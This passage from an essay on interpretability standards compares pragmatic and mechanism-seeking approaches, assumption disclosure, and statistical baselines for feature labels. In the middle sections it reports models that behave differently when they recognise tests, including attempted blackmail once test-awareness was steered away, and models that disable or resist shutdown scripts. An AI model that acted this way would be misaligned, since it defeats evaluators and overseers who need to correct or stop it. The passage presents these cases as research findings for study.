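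None of these studies independently checks the claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

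## Competing standards for what a label may claim

Researchers disagree about what labels should be used for, and therefore about how many tests a label should have to pass. Pragmatists want explanations that help them predict or control a model, and accept that several may work equally well. Realists think claims about safety require identifying the mechanism the network actually uses.

### Explanations that only have to work

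In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models where success should indicate progress towards a safety goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

The team's main illustration is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had fallen to 0%, mainly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Their understanding of the model's internals was very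 incomplete, and SAEs did no better than the simple vector.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in SAEs, and says this taught it little about whether SAEs make activations interpretable. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't.

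On this view, the non-uniqueness of steering vectors is not much of a problem. Someone who wants more polite output can use any vector that produces it, and two researchers who use different vectors are not contradicting each other.

The Sonnet result does depend on a label, though. The figure of 8% estimates how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test only if the vector removes that suspicion and nothing else. If the vector also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could cause some of the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team thinks this unlikely in this case, but also reports that several other vectors completely stopped the model from talking about being tested without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Judged by what the model said about tests, all these vectors deserve the same label, but they lead to different estimates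 of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Situations nobody has tested

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of how a proxy task can mislead. Suppose a lie detector responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". On a benchmark where every lying model writes such a sentence, the detector would score perfectly, and the labels "lying" and "admits to lying" would fit the detector equally well.

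More testing of the same kind wouldn't show how often the detector fails on models that lie without admitting it. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for cases drawn in the same way.

Joshi and colleagues' main objection to pragmatism is that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same task but fail at the real goal. A pragmatist who extrapolates from the proxy task therefore still needs some form of identifiability.

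The DeepMind team's answer is to keep looking for cases where its own proxies fail, for instance by testing on different data. This is a good answer when someone can construct the relevant cases, and realists also have to test on the inputs they can get. It is weaker for future models, or for a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

Another of the team's cases shows that an explanation can be useful for one model and fail for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification.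 A developer who assumed that confusion also explained other models' resistance would therefore sometimes have been wrong.

### The case for finding the mechanism

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older aim of understanding networks completely. An honest model and a scheming one might behave identically in every test, so the only way to tell them apart could be to examine how they compute their answers. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. A programmer who knows why a fix works can predict which changes would undo it, but one who found the fix by trying different settings cannot.

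Gao wants researchers to show that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, using increasingly strict tests. Every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

Researchers have made progress on small models. The IOI circuit, which picks the right name in GPT-2, has more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each. Gao and colleagues have since found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. They trained new models designed to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't yet explain any existing model.

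A sceptical commenter on the post makes what is probably the best objection, that no one can be certain of the answer to even one question about a network without accounting for the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could overturn the answer. The commenter then asks how realists' work differs from pragmatic interpretability if they settle for an answer that is merely better supported.

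Realism may differ from other standards in what a researcher has to defend. A realist has to explain why the evidence favours one mechanism over others that also fit, and that argument will rest on assumptions.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) say that authors should state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. One assumption in activation patching is that the patch didn't open a dormant route, and the size of the effect can't test this. Lin and Liu think papers often report a good score where they should state and defend an assumption. They call this "validation metric substitution".

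They looked for it in ten prominent papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing:

- None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them.
- None included a test that could have refuted the causal claim, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis.
- Five substituted a score for an assumption, three did so in part, and two kept them separate. Those two were both studies of how such scores can fail, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

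Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Only one person coded the papers, and the text contains at least one error, describing Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model as work on GPT-2.

In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people independently coded each paper using only its title, abstract and basic publication details. They disagreed about substitution in seven papers. Both found it in 19, and at least one found it in 26. Both found it in all six SAE papers but in only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known studies of patching illusions have made authors in that area more careful.

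Even the range of 19 to 26 may be too narrow. Another coder later went through the same records, and agreement with the stricter results was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for substitution and 0.08 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions.

Lin and Liu consider it a robust result that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section, so almost all the evidence comes from the ten papers whose main text was searched.

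A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that readers could interpret roughly half as claiming more than the evidence justifies. This count also depends on a coding rule for how strong a claim a verb like "encodes" implies.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these numbers. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy meant to identify the cause, list the assumptions, give a test or a finding that would count against each one, and explain what happens to the conclusion if one fails. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where stating assumptions gave critics something definite to attack, though it didn't end disputes.

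Authors could respond to the rule with boilerplate, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, or avoid it by replacing "causes" with a vaguer verb. A stated assumption can also be false. If the IOI paper had stated an assumption that patching opens no dormant routes, readers would have known what to check, but the assumption would still have needed testing.

### A label as an estimate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate.

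Under one standard, a researcher first specifies which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. As pragmatists argue, no choice of questions is uniquely correct. But once the researcher has chosen, the network determines which explanations have the lowest error. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

In the paper's small example, an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If you set B to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and B alone does if you set A to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit therefore leaves a tie between A and B. But if you set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, and a circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone, so the only remaining explanation includes both components.

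Running more experiments can therefore single out one of several explanations that had fit equally well. This was easy here because we knew which experiments to run. In a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, finding the right experiments is an unsolved problem.

The other requirement is a comparison with explicit alternatives, such as the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one experiment, probes at every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those at the middle layers beat the probes on the random copies. Guessing is too weak a baseline because random networks still pass on information about the words.

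If b of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the test's p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

### What "subject number" would need

Consider the direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in the output of an attention head in Gemma 2B and labelled "subject number". To treat the label as an estimate, a researcher could set up the task like this:

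1. **Behaviour:** the model's choice between "is" and "are", on sentences that include "The key to the cabinets" and "Near the cabinets, the key".
2. **Questions:** which verb the model prefers when the value along the direction comes from a different sentence.
3. **Allowed explanations:** one direction in the output of that attention head, carrying the number of the subject, of the first noun or of the nearest noun.
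4. **Error:** the share of swaps after which the model prefers a different verb from the one predicted.

The two sentence patterns are meant to distinguish the rivals. The subject differs in number from the noun nearest the verb in "The key to the cabinets", and from the first noun in "Near the cabinets, the key".

The researcher would then repeat the search for a direction on resampled sentences and on copies of Gemma with random weights. A made-up result might read: "The subject's number predicted the verb in 92% of 400 swaps (95% interval 89–94%). The best of 100 random copies reached 58% (p = 0.01). Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 did equally well, so we don't claim either is *the* subject-number direction."

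That is much more informative than the label alone, but the interval covers only swaps like the ones in the sample, not explanations that nobody listed. For example, the direction might carry the form of the coming verb rather than the number of the subject, which would fit all these sentences. A random copy is also a weak baseline, as the work on parasite features showed, so a researcher should also try to fit a rule the model can't be using.

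A determined researcher could still choose a task that favours a preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and asks only that researchers report their choice of task. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Claiming only what the evidence fixes

When many explanations fit, one can claim only what they have in common. For the unstable SAE features in GPT-2, one could make claims about the region the runs share, but not about the individual directions.

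How precisely a researcher needs to identify a network's parts depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual components.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for something that stays fixed under every change of basis. They treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time. At one token position, the activation x changes from layer to layer, and u stands for what attention brings in from other positions. They choose a list of functions of the activation, Ψ(x), such that a layer acts on the list in an approximately linear way:

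Ψ(next x) = AΨ(x) + Bu.

They want the eigenvalues of the matrix A. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that the layer only rescales, if we ignore the input u. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means the layer halves the pattern, and one above 1 means the layer amplifies it.

Mixing the functions in the list with an invertible matrix T changes A to TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. For example, suppose A multiplies "plural" by 0.9 and "subject" by 0.5. An analyst who uses their sum and difference as components instead will find a matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, but its eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.5.

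Dhor and Chen prove that the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that:

- after a layer has acted, every function in the list is still a combination of functions in the list;
- the input from other positions varies in every direction;
- no two eigenvalues are equal. (They later show that the result for eigenvalues can do without this, with a looser bound.)

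The condition on the list is the hardest to meet, and Dhor and Chen say that practical lists meet it only approximately. The condition also limits what "intrinsic" means here. Mixing the functions in a list doesn't change the eigenvalues, but using a list that spans different functions can.

Treating u as an outside input is another choice, since attention computes u partly from the same activations. Correcting for this overlap moved the eigenvalues by five to nine times the difference between estimates from two halves of the data.

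In experiments, the estimates converged in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, and in Qwen they converged at the predicted rate. The patterns predicted the effects of ablations on the IOI task better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. A test for whether two networks share the same structure also classified two networks with the same architecture but different training seeds as distinct.

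Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". Their eigenvalues could serve as a fingerprint of a particular model, with a known margin of error. But nobody can tell from an eigenvalue of 0.9 whether the model is tracking plural subjects or planning to deceive, so this approach offers more certainty but loses most of what people want labels for.

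### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers who disagree about the aim of interpretability could still agree on what each kind of claim requires. Joshi and colleagues start from Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a correlation, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular case. If a probe can predict a model's refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal but may not compute it. If changing the layer changes refusals, the effect has been shown only for the conditions tested and may not extend to a new jailbreak.

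They place necessity at the third level, because it concerns what would have happened on the same input without the component. Unlike a doctor with a patient, a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, with and without the component. It is hard to decide what counts as removing the component and what to hold fixed, since later components may compensate for a missing one.

A network can also use a part that isn't necessary. The network with two copies of X uses both A and B, but neither is necessary, because each can replace the other. The table applies these distinctions to "subject number" and adds controls based on earlier failures.

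| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Active on" plural subjects | Accurate predictions on new text, including weak activations and near misses such as "The key to the cabinets"; better scores than random directions and an untrained network | Whether the activity affects the output |
| "Sufficient to change" the verb | Swaps or steering on new sentences; a comparison with other directions at equal strength; a report of side effects | Whether the network normally relies on it, and whether other directions would do the same |
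| "Necessary for" the right verb | Removal of the whole relevant subspace, on individual sentences as well as on average; removal of random subspaces of the same size; a check for components that compensate | Whether it carries the subject's number or a constant signal that the task needs |
| "The variable the network uses" for subject number | Accurate activity and successful swaps, including on sentences where rival variables predict different verbs; evidence that unmodified activations already have this effect; failure of the same method to fit a false rule; stated and tested assumptions about other pathways | Rivals that nobody has thought of, and kinds of input that nobody has tried |
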